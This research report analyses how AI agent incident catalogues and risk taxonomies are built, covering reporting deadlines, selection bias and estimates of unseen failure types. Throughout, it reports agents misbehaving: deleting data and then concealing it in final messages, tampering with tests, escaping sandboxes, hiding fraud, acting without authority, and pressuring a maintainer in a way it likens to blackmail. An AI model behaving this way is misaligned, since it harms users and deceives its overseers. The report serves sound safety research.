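Even a finished training scenario may not reach the released model. Before training Claude Mythos 5, Anthropic had early versions of deliberately impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure and leaving the obstacle alone. It trained one version of Mythos 5 with these tasks and one without. Anthropic had little evidence that the tasks worked and some weak evidence that they made the model lazy. Employees found the version trained without them more usable, and Anthropic released that one.

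Anthropic now calls leaving the tasks out a mistake. In a later experiment, it continued training a partly trained copy of Mythos 5 with a wider set of such tasks. On a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, the copy's median score was 2 and the released model's was 4. The scenarios already existed when Anthropic trained Mythos 5, but it lacked the evidence to trust them.

Outsiders rarely have enough information to tell when this stage occurred. Claude Sonnet 5.5 caused no harm in five ROGUE-AI replications that at least four earlier models had failed, including one in which an agent copies only the empty placeholders of cloud-stored documents and then deletes the documents. Anthropic may have trained on similar cases, or the model may be more careful. Outsiders cannot tell from the scores alone whether a report of the original incident influenced the release.

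### Reporting deadlines

New laws set deadlines for disclosure to the authorities. The California and New York deadlines below come from The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026).

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, in force since January 2026 | Developers of frontier models, the most capable general models | 15 days |
| New York's RAISE Act, from 1 January 2027 | Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million | 72 hours |
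| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI, July 2025 | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| California's rules for testing autonomous vehicles | Companies testing on public roads | 10 days |

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to report serious incidents, and the code sets out how signatories can comply. A final report is due within 60 days of resolving the incident. The Act has a separate reporting duty for high-risk systems.

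In October 2026, the White House's AI task force said developers must disclose incidents immediately, Hoefer writes. Three federal agencies then published detailed, voluntary guidance. It defines a "control incident" as one in which an agent takes significant uninstructed actions that compromise its operator's controls, even if nobody outside the company suffers. The definition excludes actions caused mainly by prompt injection, so it separates failures involving an attacker from those that don't, much as Cisco's revision does. The agencies also ask for reports of near-misses.

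The deadlines for AI developers start when the company learns of the incident, so they would not have shortened the seven months before Anthropic found its fourth case. The vehicle deadline starts at the collision, which works because a driver or passenger usually notices a crash. A similar rule for agents would require developers to search their logs regularly to find the incidents they must report.

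The frontier laws also leave out many agent failures. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, criticise the RAISE Act for defining its scope by the resources needed to train a model. They would instead consider a system's autonomy, its tools and where it is used. The Replit deletion would probably have fallen outside the Act because it happened in an application company's product, and because losing a business database is far less serious than the critical harms the Act addresses.

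### Why a fast report doesn't mean a fast category

A 72-hour report can establish that something happened, but adding a category requires evidence of what kind of failure it was. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* notes that public databases mostly hold high-level information, which is enough for broad classifications and trends. It quotes a draft of the EU code under which reports would include the chain of events and a root cause analysis. Such an analysis could support a new leaf category, but the report goes to the authorities, and the people who maintain taxonomies may never see it.

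Companies also have reasons to say little. A candid report may reveal what engineers knew and when, and Hoefer points out that this could help a plaintiff or prosecutor as much as a safety researcher. Matias and Zhang note that no standards exist for incident reports or for the analysis that follows, so two companies could both meet a deadline with reports that coders cannot compare.

Early explanations may also be wrong. On 30 July, Anthropic said the models had believed their targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation and blamed the error partly on its wish to disclose quickly. In the 41 days between the two accounts, its researchers reran the models from points within the original logs and varied the evidence that the targets were real. Mythos 5 continued to attack when they strengthened that evidence, and stopped only when it was unambiguous.

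A team that rushed to add a category on 30 July might have called it "mistakes a real system for a simulation". That category would not have fitted Claude Opus 4.7, which recognised its target as a real company but assumed the company was part of the exercise. It would not have fitted the fourth case either. SecurityWeek reports that the model in that case never reasoned that it was in a simulation, and that 87% of its reasoning treated the systems it attacked as part of the exercise. The category would have described at most two of the four cases, and scenarios based on it would have tested for the wrong mistake in the others.

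### Provisional categories

Medicine can add categories quickly without rewriting the whole classification. The World Health Organization's International Classification of Diseases, tenth revision, reserves codes U00 to U49 for new diseases of uncertain cause and for emergencies. In early 2020 the organisation assigned U07.1 to COVID-19 cases confirmed by a laboratory test and U07.2 to cases diagnosed without one. Doctors could then count the disease separately while researchers were still learning how it behaved.

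A risk taxonomy could reserve codes in the same way. After the first well-documented case, a team would add a provisional leaf named for what the agent did, such as "attacks a system outside the permitted scope during a test". That name would have fitted all four Anthropic cases on 30 July and would still have fitted after the company changed its explanation. Separate labels for cases with a full log and cases known only from a public account would serve the same purpose as the two COVID-19 codes. Scenario writers could start at once and vary the possible causes, including a model that mistakes a real target for a simulated one and a model that recognizes the target as real.

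At the next scheduled version, the team would make the leaf permanent, merge it into a neighbour or retire it, but never reuse its code. This limits the damage from a bad early definition, though some recoding work remains. American hospitals could not use U07.1, the code for COVID-19, until 1 April 2020 and recorded earlier cases under a general coronavirus code, so the data had a break even though the system was fast.

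Provisional categories for agent failures will need merging more often than provisional disease codes. COVID-19 had one cause and soon had a laboratory test, but two agents can delete a database for unrelated reasons, and no test can settle which category each failure belongs in. Provisional categories therefore work better in taxonomies used to write tests, where a duplicate wastes a few dollars, than in those used to count trends or train detectors.

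Waiting for clear numbers also has drawbacks. Counts of deepfake incidents surged in 2023, but after adjusting for media attention and the spread of the tools, Abraham and colleagues dated the underlying change to March 2022. The exact date is uncertain because the adjustment relies on a rough measure, the number of GitHub users who had bookmarked the software. Still, a team that waited for the raw count to rise could have recognized the change about a year late.

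Abraham and colleagues also propose tracking each type of incident through phases, from no evidence of occurrence to rare occurrence, then rapid expansion, then a stable level with or without effective controls. A taxonomy could update a leaf's phase every month without changing its definition, but assigning phases automatically from news-based counts would be unreliable. For autonomous vehicles, phases derived from the AI Incident Database matched those from California's mandatory collision records in only 15% of months, compared with about 10% expected by chance. The researchers recommend that a panel of experts decide the phase, using the counts as one source of evidence.

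## Do categories drawn from incidents favour failures that are already visible?

A catalogue of incidents contains only the failures that somebody noticed and made public. Its counts depend both on how often agents fail and on how often people find out, and we cannot separate the two from the counts alone. A developer who builds a taxonomy from such records may give a frequent but hard-to-notice failure too few scenarios, or no category at all.

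### The selection argument

Take one type of failure. Let N be the number of times it happens in a year, and p the chance that any one occurrence ends up in the records. The expected number of records is N × p, and the type's expected share of the catalogue is roughly

share of type *i* = N*ᵢ* p*ᵢ* / (N₁p₁ + N₂p₂ + …)

If p were the same for every type, it would cancel out and the records would show the true proportions. But p can differ widely between types, as in this example with invented figures.

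| | Agent deletes a live database | Agent falsely reports that a test passed |
|---|---|---|
| Occurrences | 10 | 100 |
| Chance that one occurrence reaches the records | 50% | 1% |
| Expected records | 5 | 1 |
| Share of the failures | 9% | 91% |
| Share of the expected records | 83% | 17% |
| Chance of no record at all | 0.1% | 37% |

False test reports are ten times as common as deletions but appear in the records one fifth as often. The last row matters more for a taxonomy because it shows that someone who reads every record still has more than a one-in-three chance of never learning that false test reports happen. This figure assumes that occurrences come to light independently.

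p can be as low as 1% even if nobody hides any cases. If users notice half of the cases, a fifth of those users complain in public and a catalogue's curators find a tenth of the complaints, then 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.1 = 1% of cases reach the catalogue. The curators' rules can lower p further. If a catalogue only accepts cases that caused harm, p is zero for near misses.

Trends in incident counts have the same problem as shares. In the ROGUE-AI catalogue by Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M, incidents without an attacker rose from 13 in 2025 to 77 in the first ten months of 2026, while those with an attacker rose from 50 to 59. Wider use of agents could explain the jump, but several AI companies also started publishing their own incidents, which could explain it too.

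### Demonstrated attacks and real-world harm

The same catalogue provides the strongest evidence that how failures come to light affects which types appear. It draws its 199 eligible incidents from public reports, and 161 of them fall into two large groups.

| | Incidents | With an attacker | Caused by prompt injection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks that researchers demonstrated on released products | 89 | 88 | 76 |
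| Harm in the real world | 72 | 10 | 2 |

The other 38 are vendors' evaluations and attack campaigns described in threat reports. Prompt injection is the most common cause across the whole catalogue, with 82 incidents (41%). But it accounts for less than 3% of the real-world harms, where the leading causes are acting on the wrong target (23 incidents) and taking high-impact actions that didn't require approval (21). Prompt injection would therefore drop from first to close to last if a taxonomy team ranked its categories by real-world harms alone instead of by total count.

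The contrast would hold even if some of the labels were wrong. When a language model relabelled the 72 real-world cases without seeing the original labels, its labels matched the originals on whether there was an attacker in 66 cases. Even if the other six were all wrongly labelled as having no attacker, 56 of the 72 would still have none. The catalogue puts ten attack campaigns in a separate group and leaves out agents whose owners meant to do harm. Adding the ten campaigns to the real-world cases would lower the share without an attacker from 86% to 76%.

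The real-world cases are a selected sample too, so they don't establish that security researchers have exaggerated prompt injection. Data loss is the most common harm among them, with 32 cases, compared with 10 in which data leaked. In the researchers' demonstrations of prompt injection, leaked data was the most common result, with 44 cases. An owner will soon notice that a database has been deleted but may not notice that one has been copied. Prompt injection could therefore seem rarer than it is because some cases go undetected. The causes rank differently in the two groups, but the comparison can't show which ranking is closer to the truth.

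ROGUE-AI's replications help because code checks for the harm, so the result doesn't depend on a victim noticing it. The table shows how often each model caused harm when the hazard was present.

| Model | No attacker | Instructions planted in content | Malicious or altered components |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-luna | 20% | 7% | 49% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 24% | 9% | 73% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 26% | 0% | 62% |
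| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 31% | 22% | 62% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 29% | 28% | 67% |

Planted instructions caused less harm than ordinary hazards for all five models, though the difference for DeepSeek-V4-Flash is negligible. This gives only partial support to the view that the real-world pattern is partly genuine, because the replications come from the same public reports, and how often agents cause harm once they meet a hazard does not show how often they meet it.

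The last column shows that malicious plugins and tools, which always involve an attacker, did more harm in the replications than any other cause. A developer who stopped testing for attacks because 62 of the 72 cases had no attacker would drop the scenarios these agents fail most often.

### How the mix of reports shapes the totals

The Agent Incident Registry, the catalogue of 487 public records by Kumar and colleagues, shows the same effect in its figures for realised harm.

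| How the event surfaced | Records | Realised harm |
|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 (84%) |
| Safety failure without an attacker | 92 | 87 (95%) |
| Responsible disclosure | 199 | 2 (1%) |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 (3%) |
| **All records** | **487** | **184 (38%)** |

The overall figure of 38% mostly reflects how many records of each kind the registry holds, and it doesn't describe any of the four groups. If security researchers published another 285 disclosures and demonstrations with the same results as the existing 285, the share with realised harm would fall from 38% to 24% without any agent becoming safer.

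A few prolific publishers can have a similar influence. A generative system took the action itself in 336 records, and 81 of these (24%) involved realised harm. Removing the largest source, a security research site, raises the figure to 31%, because none of its 75 records involved realised harm. Removing the ten largest sources raises it to 40%. Kumar and colleagues present these results as tests of how much the figure depends on a few sources. Neither 31% nor 40% is a better estimate than 24%, since nothing suggests that the remaining records are representative of agents in general.

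Selection can also create a pattern that looks like a cause. In the same 336 records, the share with realised harm rises with the agent's independence:

- Assistants: 8%
- Agents that need approval for consequential actions: 8%
- Semi-autonomous agents: 24%
- Fully autonomous agents: 54%

In the raw figures, autonomy appears to make agents several times as harmful, mostly because the mix of reports differs between levels of autonomy. Disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm, make up 76 of the 83 records on assistants but only 26 of the 59 on fully autonomous agents. Kumar and colleagues recalculated the shares for the full catalogue as if every level of autonomy had the same mix, and got 42%, 41%, 34% and 45%. Some of the groups behind the adjustment contain only one or two records, so it doesn't show that autonomy is harmless. A team that had already given autonomous agents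 their own branch because of the raw figures would need another reason for it.

### What stays out of view

Agents sometimes omit or deny the harm they caused when they write their final message, so a user who reads only that message won't know there is anything to report. In ROGUE-AI's tests, GPT-5.6-luna did this in 18 of the 49 sessions where it caused harm, and Gemini 3.5 Flash did it in more than half of its harmful sessions.

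In the taxonomy by Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon, 152 of the 695 incidents fall in a category for errors that nobody catches in time. All of them were eventually discovered, or they would not be in the corpus. In one, an agent from Lovable, a service that builds applications from descriptions, wrote a login check that admitted the people it should have blocked. More than 170 applications went live with the flaw, and one exposed 18,697 user records. In another, an academic spotted invented references in a report that Deloitte had sold to the Australian government for A$440,000. The 152 cases show that late discovery is common among known failures, but they are little help in estimating how many failures remain unknown.

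Deliberate concealment is even harder to count. None of the 44 cases in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* involved an agent effectively disabling monitoring or erasing its logs, but such cases would be among the least likely to appear in the collection. METR acknowledges that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

Even testers may not be watching when a failure happens. The UK's AI Security Institute had no purpose-built system for monitoring one of its evaluations in real time, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. In some runs, agents went beyond their instructions even though they could have finished the task as intended. The institute found this afterwards because it had kept records and examined them, which most people who use an agent don't do.

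Harm that develops slowly rarely produces an event that anyone can record. The Carnegie Mellon corpus includes a fatal crash in which a Tesla driver had come to rely on the car's Autopilot over months of uneventful use. During the last 37 minutes that the system was engaged, the driver's hands were on the wheel for 25 seconds. Other drivers may have developed the same habit without crashing, and an incident database would not include them.

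Diffuse harm happens all at once, but to so many people that each loses very little. If a coding agent's poor choices added $2 a month to the bills of 500,000 customers (invented figures), the total would be $1 million a month, and possibly nobody would complain. Paeth and colleagues, who edit the AI Incident Database, write that some harms to society may be impossible to observe in any individual. They still list such cases, but find them the hardest to analyse and compare. MIT gives worker displacement as an example of a harm that its severity scale for single incidents cannot capture.

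Near misses are also missing, in their case because people seldom report an accident that didn't happen. The AI Incident Database does accept them, and one of its early entries concerns Uber's self-driving cars running red lights. But only 5 of the registry's 92 safety failures involved no realised harm, and Kumar and colleagues note that safeguards that hold are seldom reported. When the Texas A&M team ran two commercial coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, through the Replit replication, both asked for permission instead of breaking the freeze. An ordinary user would have refused and carried on working, and nobody would have learned that the agent had come close to deleting the data, or what stopped it.

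Incidents inside organisations reach the public when the organisation chooses to publish them. Of METR's 44 cases, 21 come from Anthropic's own reports on its models, and only 2 came anonymously from companies. Another 18 come from METR's own evaluations, where it found more than 100 solutions that involved cheating and kept the most interesting. In the ROGUE-AI catalogue, 53 incidents involve Anthropic's products and 50 involve OpenAI's, compared with 22 for Google's and 11 for Microsoft's. The Texas A&M team suggests that these totals follow the size and openness of each company's user base. Using them to rank companies by safety would penalise companies for disclosing incidents.

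Incident collections can also miss failures that are not reported in English. Kumar and colleagues know some events outside the English-speaking world only through English summaries. The Carnegie Mellon team expects its corpus to over-represent English-language journalism, severe outcomes and consumer products. An agent could misread a polite refusal in Japanese, or apply the wrong country's rules to a benefits claim, without any English-language report describing the failure.

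### Lists drawn up in advance have blind spots too

Categories derived from theory rather than incidents can cover failures that nobody has reported. But theorists also choose what to think about, and many have thought mainly about attackers.

InjecAgent, the collection of prompt-injection tests that Kumar and colleagues compared with their registry, covers only three of the registry's 12 attack surfaces. It pairs each of 17 tools that a user might call with each of 62 attacker goals, for a total of 1,054 tests. Kumar and colleagues matched the tools to the kinds of product in the registry and assigned 434 tests to workplace assistants, 434 to browser agents and 186 to coding agents. They assigned none to the other nine surfaces, which include plugins, memory stores and multi-agent systems.

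Because every test plants an attacker's instruction in a tool's output, a larger set built by the same method would still miss failures that occur without an attacker. To cover those failures, a designer would have to write tests that contain no hostile text and instead vary the workload, the state of the system, the agent's permissions or its recovery from errors. The audit covers only one set of tests, so it can't show how common the gap is.

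*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) classifies 40 agent-safety benchmarks published up to March 2026 by what puts the agent under pressure to misbehave. (A different Li led the work on ATBench.)

| Source of the pressure | Sets of tests |
|---|---|
| Harmful content in the agent's surroundings | 13 |
| Interaction between agents | 9 |
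| The task or its incentives, with no explicit adversary | 8 |
| The agent's own tendencies, such as resisting shutdown | 6 |
| A user who asks for something harmful | 4 |

Only 14 of the 40 sets focus on pressure from the task itself or from the agent's own tendencies. None was designed mainly to test reliability, for example whether an agent behaves just as safely when a user rephrases a request, or whether an early mistake grows over a long plan. The review also found that nobody had validated the results against data on real incidents.

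An incident can reveal a failure that tests miss, even in a category with many tests. Seven test sets focus on failures of memory, but the six devoted entirely to memory all involve attacks, such as planting false information. None tests what happens when an agent shortens its own conversation history to save space and drops a safety instruction. The OpenClaw agent lost its user's instruction to only suggest deletions in this way, then deleted more than 200 of her emails despite her orders to stop.

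A second example is *owner-harm*, meaning harm to the person or company that deploys the agent. *Owner-Harm* (2026) used real incidents to define eight categories of it. A safety system that caught every case in a standard set of criminal requests scored at most 14.8% when prompt injection turned an agent against its owner, because such actions often look innocent. A filter that judges only the content of an action won't distinguish emailing a customer list to a colleague, which is routine, from emailing it to a stranger, which is a serious breach. These tests involved an attacker, so they don't measure unprovoked harm like the Replit deletion.

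The choice of tests affects conclusions about models as well as categories. When Li and colleagues ran twelve models on four sets of tests, they found no sign that the four rankings agreed. In tests of compliance with harmful requests, Grok 4.20 was the least safe of the models tested, but it was the safest on one of the two prompt injection sets. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro failed every case sampled from one injection set and none from the other. A gap that wide could come from how the team ran the tests, but it is still a reason to distrust any claim that a model has passed "prompt injection" as a category.

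The review's figures are somewhat dated. The Texas A&M team lists several newer sets of tests in which harmless requests lead to harm, and almost all the tests of agents' own tendencies date from 2025 and 2026. Designers are therefore correcting the bias towards attackers, partly because incidents have drawn attention to it.

### Can different sources correct one another?

Sources that miss different failures can complement one another, as users' complaints on GitHub and research papers did for coding agents. Even sources of the same kind can record different incidents. The Carnegie Mellon team compared incidents with "agent" in the title in two repositories, 20 from AIAAIC and 16 from the AI Incident Database, and found only six in both, so anyone using just one repository would have missed many of the other's cases.

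But adding sources only helps with failures that at least one of them would record. Both repositories depend largely on published reports, so combining them doesn't help find errors that no journalist hears about. The Carnegie Mellon team's saturation check drew its extra cases from the same two repositories, so it is weak evidence that the categories cover failures outside the public record.

Sources that record behaviour whether or not anyone complains are more useful for this purpose. In 27 incidents in the ROGUE-AI catalogue, an agent exceeded its permitted scope to reach its goal, for example by tampering with a test or escaping a sandbox. Of these, 21 come from vendors' evaluations, where staff can read the logs, and only one comes from ordinary use of coding agents. By contrast, of the 25 incidents in which an agent acted on the wrong target, 21 come from ordinary use of coding agents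 and 2 from evaluations.

Two explanations fit these figures. Evaluations often set very hard or impossible tasks, which may push agents to exceed their scope more often than everyday work does. Or coding agents may also exceed their scope in everyday work, but go unnoticed because users don't read the logs. The August 2026 study of coding sessions partly supports the second explanation, since it found agents evading checks on their own work in real use. When a category appears in only one kind of source, there is therefore good reason to search the others for it.

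### A valid category with an unreliable count

The selection argument weakens claims about how often a failure happens much more than claims that it can happen, because a single case can show that a failure is possible, however unusual it was for that case to come to light. The result of the Replit replication would hold whether the original incident were one of ten such incidents or one of ten thousand.

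One bias therefore affects which leaves exist, and a separate one affects how many scenarios each leaf receives. Suppose a developer has 600 scenarios to divide between the two invented failures from the start of this section.

| How the developer divides 600 scenarios | Deleted database | False test report |
|---|---|---|
| In proportion to the expected records | 500 | 100 |
| In proportion to the records, if no false report was recorded | 600 | 0 |
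| Equally between the known leaves, if both are known | 300 | 300 |
| In proportion to true frequency, if anyone knew it | 55 | 545 |

Dividing the scenarios equally among the leaf categories, much as AgentDoG 1.5's balancing does, removes much of the distortion without any drawback, but only if the taxonomy already has a leaf category for false reports.

Even true frequency isn't an ideal basis for setting training priorities, because a deleted database usually does more harm than a false test report, and training on one type of failure may also reduce another. Li and colleagues found that only 2 of the 40 sets of tests weight failures by severity. A developer without reliable frequencies can still consider both factors and use record counts mainly to find examples. Kumar and colleagues likewise warn that the number of records in their registry should not set priorities for testing.

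ROGUE-AI shows how easily incident counts can regain their influence on a sample. Of the catalogue's 38 classes of setting and cause, the largest, prompt injection on coding agents, had 27 incidents, while 14 had only one. The Texas A&M team first picked one or two incidents from each class so that the large classes wouldn't dominate. It then rebuilt more incidents from the same classes, and 43 of the final 108 replications (40%) involve planted instructions, almost exactly their 41% share of the catalogue. Actions on the wrong target, the most common cause of real-world harm, account for 10. The imbalance is not a flaw in the study, which was designed to test reports, but a developer who trained on the full set without reweighting it would reproduce the catalogue's emphasis on attacks.

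A bias can also operate within a single leaf of the taxonomy. Categories come from cases that somebody noticed, so scenarios modelled on those cases tend to involve obvious damage. The team tested Codex and Claude Code on ten replications of destructive actions, and in nine of them the agents caused no harm in 54 sessions. In the tenth, the agent had to move documents stored in iCloud, some of which were only empty placeholders on the user's computer. The copies passed the check the user had asked for, so nothing appeared to be wrong, and both products then deleted the originals in all six sessions. A developer who tested only the nine more conspicuous hazards would have concluded that these agents no longer destroy data.

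## How can missing failure types be estimated and searched for?

Counts of the known failure types give some idea of how many a taxonomy is missing, though not which ones. The table gives three estimates, all calculated for this report from other researchers' published counts.

| Question | Method | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| How often will the next reported incident belong to a class with no incidents so far? | Good-Turing | 14 / 199 | About 7% |
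| How many incidents with "agent" in the title exist, including those that two repositories both missed? | Capture-recapture | 20 × 16 / 6 | About 53, against 30 found |
| What share of overlooked incidents could still need a new category? | Zero-event bound | 1 − 0.05^(1/23) | Up to about 12% |

### Types seen only once

The statistician I. J. Good published the first method in 1953 and credited it to Alan Turing. It estimates the chance that the next case belongs to a type nobody has seen:

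P(new type) ≈ f₁ / n

Here n is the number of cases and f₁ is the number of types with exactly one case. To see why this works, we can set aside each case in turn and check whether its type appears among the others. The type is missing only when the case is its sole example, so the share of cases whose type would be new is f₁/n.

The ROGUE-AI catalogue by Wang and colleagues at Texas A&M contains 199 incidents in 38 classes of setting and root cause. Fourteen of these classes have only one incident, so about 7% of further incidents (14/199) would fall in a new class. Six classes have two incidents. The Chao1 estimator, which *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) also uses, turns these two counts into an estimate of the total number of classes. It gives 38 + 14²/(2 × 6), or about 54, which leaves about 16 to find.

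The 7% is imprecise because it rests on only 199 cases. A common large-sample approximation gives a range of about 2% to 12%. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives an error bound that holds for any mix of types, as long as the cases are drawn independently from it. For 199 cases at 95% confidence, the bound is 36 percentage points, so the true figure could in principle be as high as 43%.

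The method also assumes that the mix of incidents stays the same, but the catalogue's mix changed a great deal between 2025 and 2026. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) adds that the result can be read as a risk to users only if each case is a real encounter by a user, which rules out a curated list with one entry per defect. The Texas A&M team merged duplicate reports, so the 7% applies to the next distinct incident to become public, not to the next failure a user encounters.

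Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas call the estimate an upper bound because it is slightly too high on average. In their simulation of 20 equally common bugs and 25 reports, the estimate averaged 29.3%, while the true figure averaged 27.7%. But it fell below the true figure in almost half of the samples, so a single estimate like the 7% could easily be too low.

### The effect of finer leaves

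The same 199 incidents give very different answers when someone sorts them more or less finely.

| How the incidents are sorted | Types with one incident | Estimated chance of a new type |
|---|---|---|
| By setting | 0 | 0% |
| By root cause | 1 | 0.5% |
| By setting and root cause together | 14 | 7% |
| Every incident as its own type | 199 | 100% |

Finer categories hold fewer cases each, so more categories contain only one case. In an extreme example from *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models*, a strict rule grouped sampled items by shared words. Nearly every item counted as its own type, and the estimate stayed near 100% however many items the researchers drew. A team therefore has to fix the level of detail before it calculates an estimate, and it can't compare the result with one from a coarser taxonomy.

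The 0.5% figure for root causes can't show whether an unknown cause exists, because the annotation guide offered a fixed list of causes with no "other" option. All nine causes that the catalogue allows already have at least one incident, so the chance of a new label is zero. The 7% figure covers only new combinations of known settings and causes, such as a browser agent that acts on the wrong account.

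Two groups of cases could contain an unknown cause. The first is the 27 incidents labelled "unchecked authority", which is partly a residual category because labellers could choose it only when no other cause applied. The second is the cases behind 22 labels, across everything the team recorded, on which three language models gave three different answers. Rereading both groups with a "none of these" option would be a better test for a new cause than any formula.

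### Overlap between two lists

Capture-recapture comes from ecology. Researchers catch and mark some animals, release them, and later see how many marked ones turn up in a second catch. With two lists of n₁ and n₂ incidents and m in both, the estimated total is

N ≈ n₁ × n₂ / m

Wang and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon compared incidents with "agent" in the title from two databases. AIAAIC had 20, the AI Incident Database had 16, and six were in both. The AI Incident Database therefore had 30% of AIAAIC's incidents. If it also had 30% of all such incidents, the total would be about 53. The two databases together contain 30, so about 23 would be missing from both.

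Six shared incidents are a weak basis for an estimate, since five would give a total of 64 and eight would give 40. Matching entries across lists is also difficult. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) notes that the AI Incident Database sometimes gives closely related events a single title when the press treats them as one story, while another list might separate them.

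The formula assumes that appearing on one list doesn't make an incident more likely to appear on the other. That is doubtful here because both repositories rely mainly on news and trade media, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) points out. As an invented example, suppose journalists covered 50 of 100 incidents, and each repository independently picked up 40% of those 50. Each list would have 20 incidents, with 8 in common, and the formula would give a total of 50, leaving out the 50 incidents that journalists didn't cover.

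The estimate of 53 is therefore probably too low for agent incidents in general. However, inconsistent labeling could raise the estimate, because an incident labeled an "agent" failure in one repository and a "chatbot" failure in the other would not count as shared.

Capture-recapture estimates don't work when one list includes records copied from the other. *The FlightFinder Occurrence Corpus* (2026), a merged dataset of aviation accidents, describes dropping a planned estimate because the dataset had already absorbed both comparison lists. The overlap between the dataset and those lists would have resulted from copying, which no statistical adjustment could fix. The same problem rules out pairing the AI Incident Database with the MIT tracker, which relabels the database's records.

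A developer can create a more suitable pair by having two people review the same session logs separately. Software engineers already estimate how many faults remain undiscovered from the overlap between independent inspectors' findings. The estimate would still be too low if both reviewers tended to miss the same things, such as a check that the agent skipped without reporting it.

### When no new type turns up

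The Carnegie Mellon team found 23 relevant incidents in a random sample of the records its search had left out, and none needed a new failure mode. Suppose a share q of all such overlooked incidents did need one. The chance of finding none among 23 would be (1 − q)²³. Setting this to 5% gives

q = 1 − 0.05^(1/23) ≈ 12%

At 95% confidence, up to about 12% of the overlooked incidents could fall outside the 12 modes and need a new one. The sample covered 280 of the 2,775 unread records. At the same rate, the full set probably contains about 228 relevant incidents, of which up to about 28 could need a new mode.

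To lower the bound to 5%, the team would need to find 59 overlooked incidents with no new mode among them. At the same rate of discovery, that would mean reading about 720 records. The calculation also assumes that coders recognise a case that doesn't fit. The researchers doing the check had written the modes themselves, and they could assign several to one incident, which made a complete misfit less likely. New coders with an explicit "none of these" option would provide a stricter test.

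### Random samples of session logs

A random sample of logs can reveal failures that never become incidents, but it has to be large enough to contain the failure, and the reviewer has to notice it. For a 95% chance of catching at least one case, the number of sessions needed is roughly

n ≈ 3 / (p × s)

where p is the share of sessions with the failure and s is the chance that the reviewer spots it. If a failure occurs once in 10,000 sessions and reviewers notice half of the cases, they need about 60,000 sessions. A sample of 8,600, the size of the August 2026 study of coding agents, would catch such a failure only about a third of the time.

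OpenAI has used past conversations with users to look for problems before a model's release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) had a new model write the responses in these conversations, then searched the results for new kinds of misbehaviour and estimated how often known kinds would occur. The study used about 1.3 million conversations, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail*. For GPT-5.4, the team finalised its predictions before seeing any data from the release.

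OpenAI reports that the method revealed new forms of misalignment before release. It also reports on its alignment blog that outsiders could predict failure rates surprisingly well with WildChat, a public collection of conversations. Agents are harder to test this way because their actions change files and accounts, so a replay also needs a copy of the original environment.

Log reviewers also need to know when to stop. A reviewer who recalculates an ordinary confidence bound after every batch, and stops as soon as it looks low enough, will sometimes stop because of a lucky run. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) introduces a bound that remains valid however often a developer checks it.

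The method works like a series of bets that the chance of a session revealing a new failure type is below some threshold, say 10%. With moderate stakes, a session without a new type might multiply the bettor's money by 1.05, and a session with one might multiply it by 0.55. If the true chance were still 10% or more, the bettor would have at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20 times the starting sum. Reaching that sum is therefore good evidence that the chance has fallen below 10%. The full method averages over many stakes and starting points, so the many new types found early don't ruin the bettor.

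Li and colleagues at MIT and Stanford tested the method on about 5,000 real coding sessions from SWE-chat. A language model described the failures, and software grouped the descriptions into 538 categories. The chance that the next session would show a new category started at about 15% and slowly fell below 10%. On average, the method needed 3,045 sessions to certify that this chance was below 10%. Using a cheap automatic labeller with random audits reduced the trusted labels needed to 896 but raised the sessions needed to 8,943.

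These figures depend on the 538 narrow categories. A taxonomy team could instead count a failure as new only if it fits no existing leaf, which would usually mean counting fewer new failures and stopping the search earlier. The team can also sample risky work more heavily and correct for the oversampling afterwards. If database work makes up 2% of use but 20% of the sample, each new failure found there counts as one tenth of a failure. Neither choice accounts for severity, because the method counts trivial and catastrophic new failures alike. Li and colleagues accept that sampling cannot set an upper limit on expected harm when a failure too rare to detect could do unlimited damage.

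### Searching in simulations

Researchers can create the conditions for rare and serious failures instead of waiting for the failures to happen. In summer 2026, Lynch and colleagues thought of situations where a failure would matter, wrote each as a simulated deployment and ran it with Petri, Anthropic's open-source tool for auditing models. They then read the transcripts themselves and tried variations on the most worrying ones.

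One scenario can suggest more than one taxonomy leaf. In a fictional company closure, GPT-5.5 sent eleven investors a payout figure that the company's lawyer had not approved and deleted the line recording a $35,000 payment to the founder. In another run, it contacted the investors to warn them after the founder had told it to stop acting. The model helped hide fraud in the first run and acted without authority in the second. These failures call for different training.

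The researchers tuned the scenarios to draw out failures, so the results can't show how common failures are. They also ran each final scenario only 20 times per model, so a model that never failed could still have a true failure rate of up to 14% in that scenario. Models may also behave differently when a scenario looks like a test. In 12 of 20 runs of the scenario where Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged an experiment, it wrote that the situation might be an evaluation. It sabotaged the experiment at similar rates whether or not it wrote this, but the groups are too small to establish whether the rates differ.

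Real events sometimes resemble what such searches find. After a volunteer maintainer of matplotlib, a widely used plotting library, rejected code from an OpenClaw agent, the agent published a personal attack on him. Lynch and colleagues describe this as an attempt to force him to change his decision, while the Carnegie Mellon team calls the post retaliatory. Under either description, the attack resembles the blackmail that Anthropic had seen only in simulations the year before, though it is milder. A taxonomy with a category for pressuring people who obstruct the agent would have covered it.

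### Reserving categories in advance

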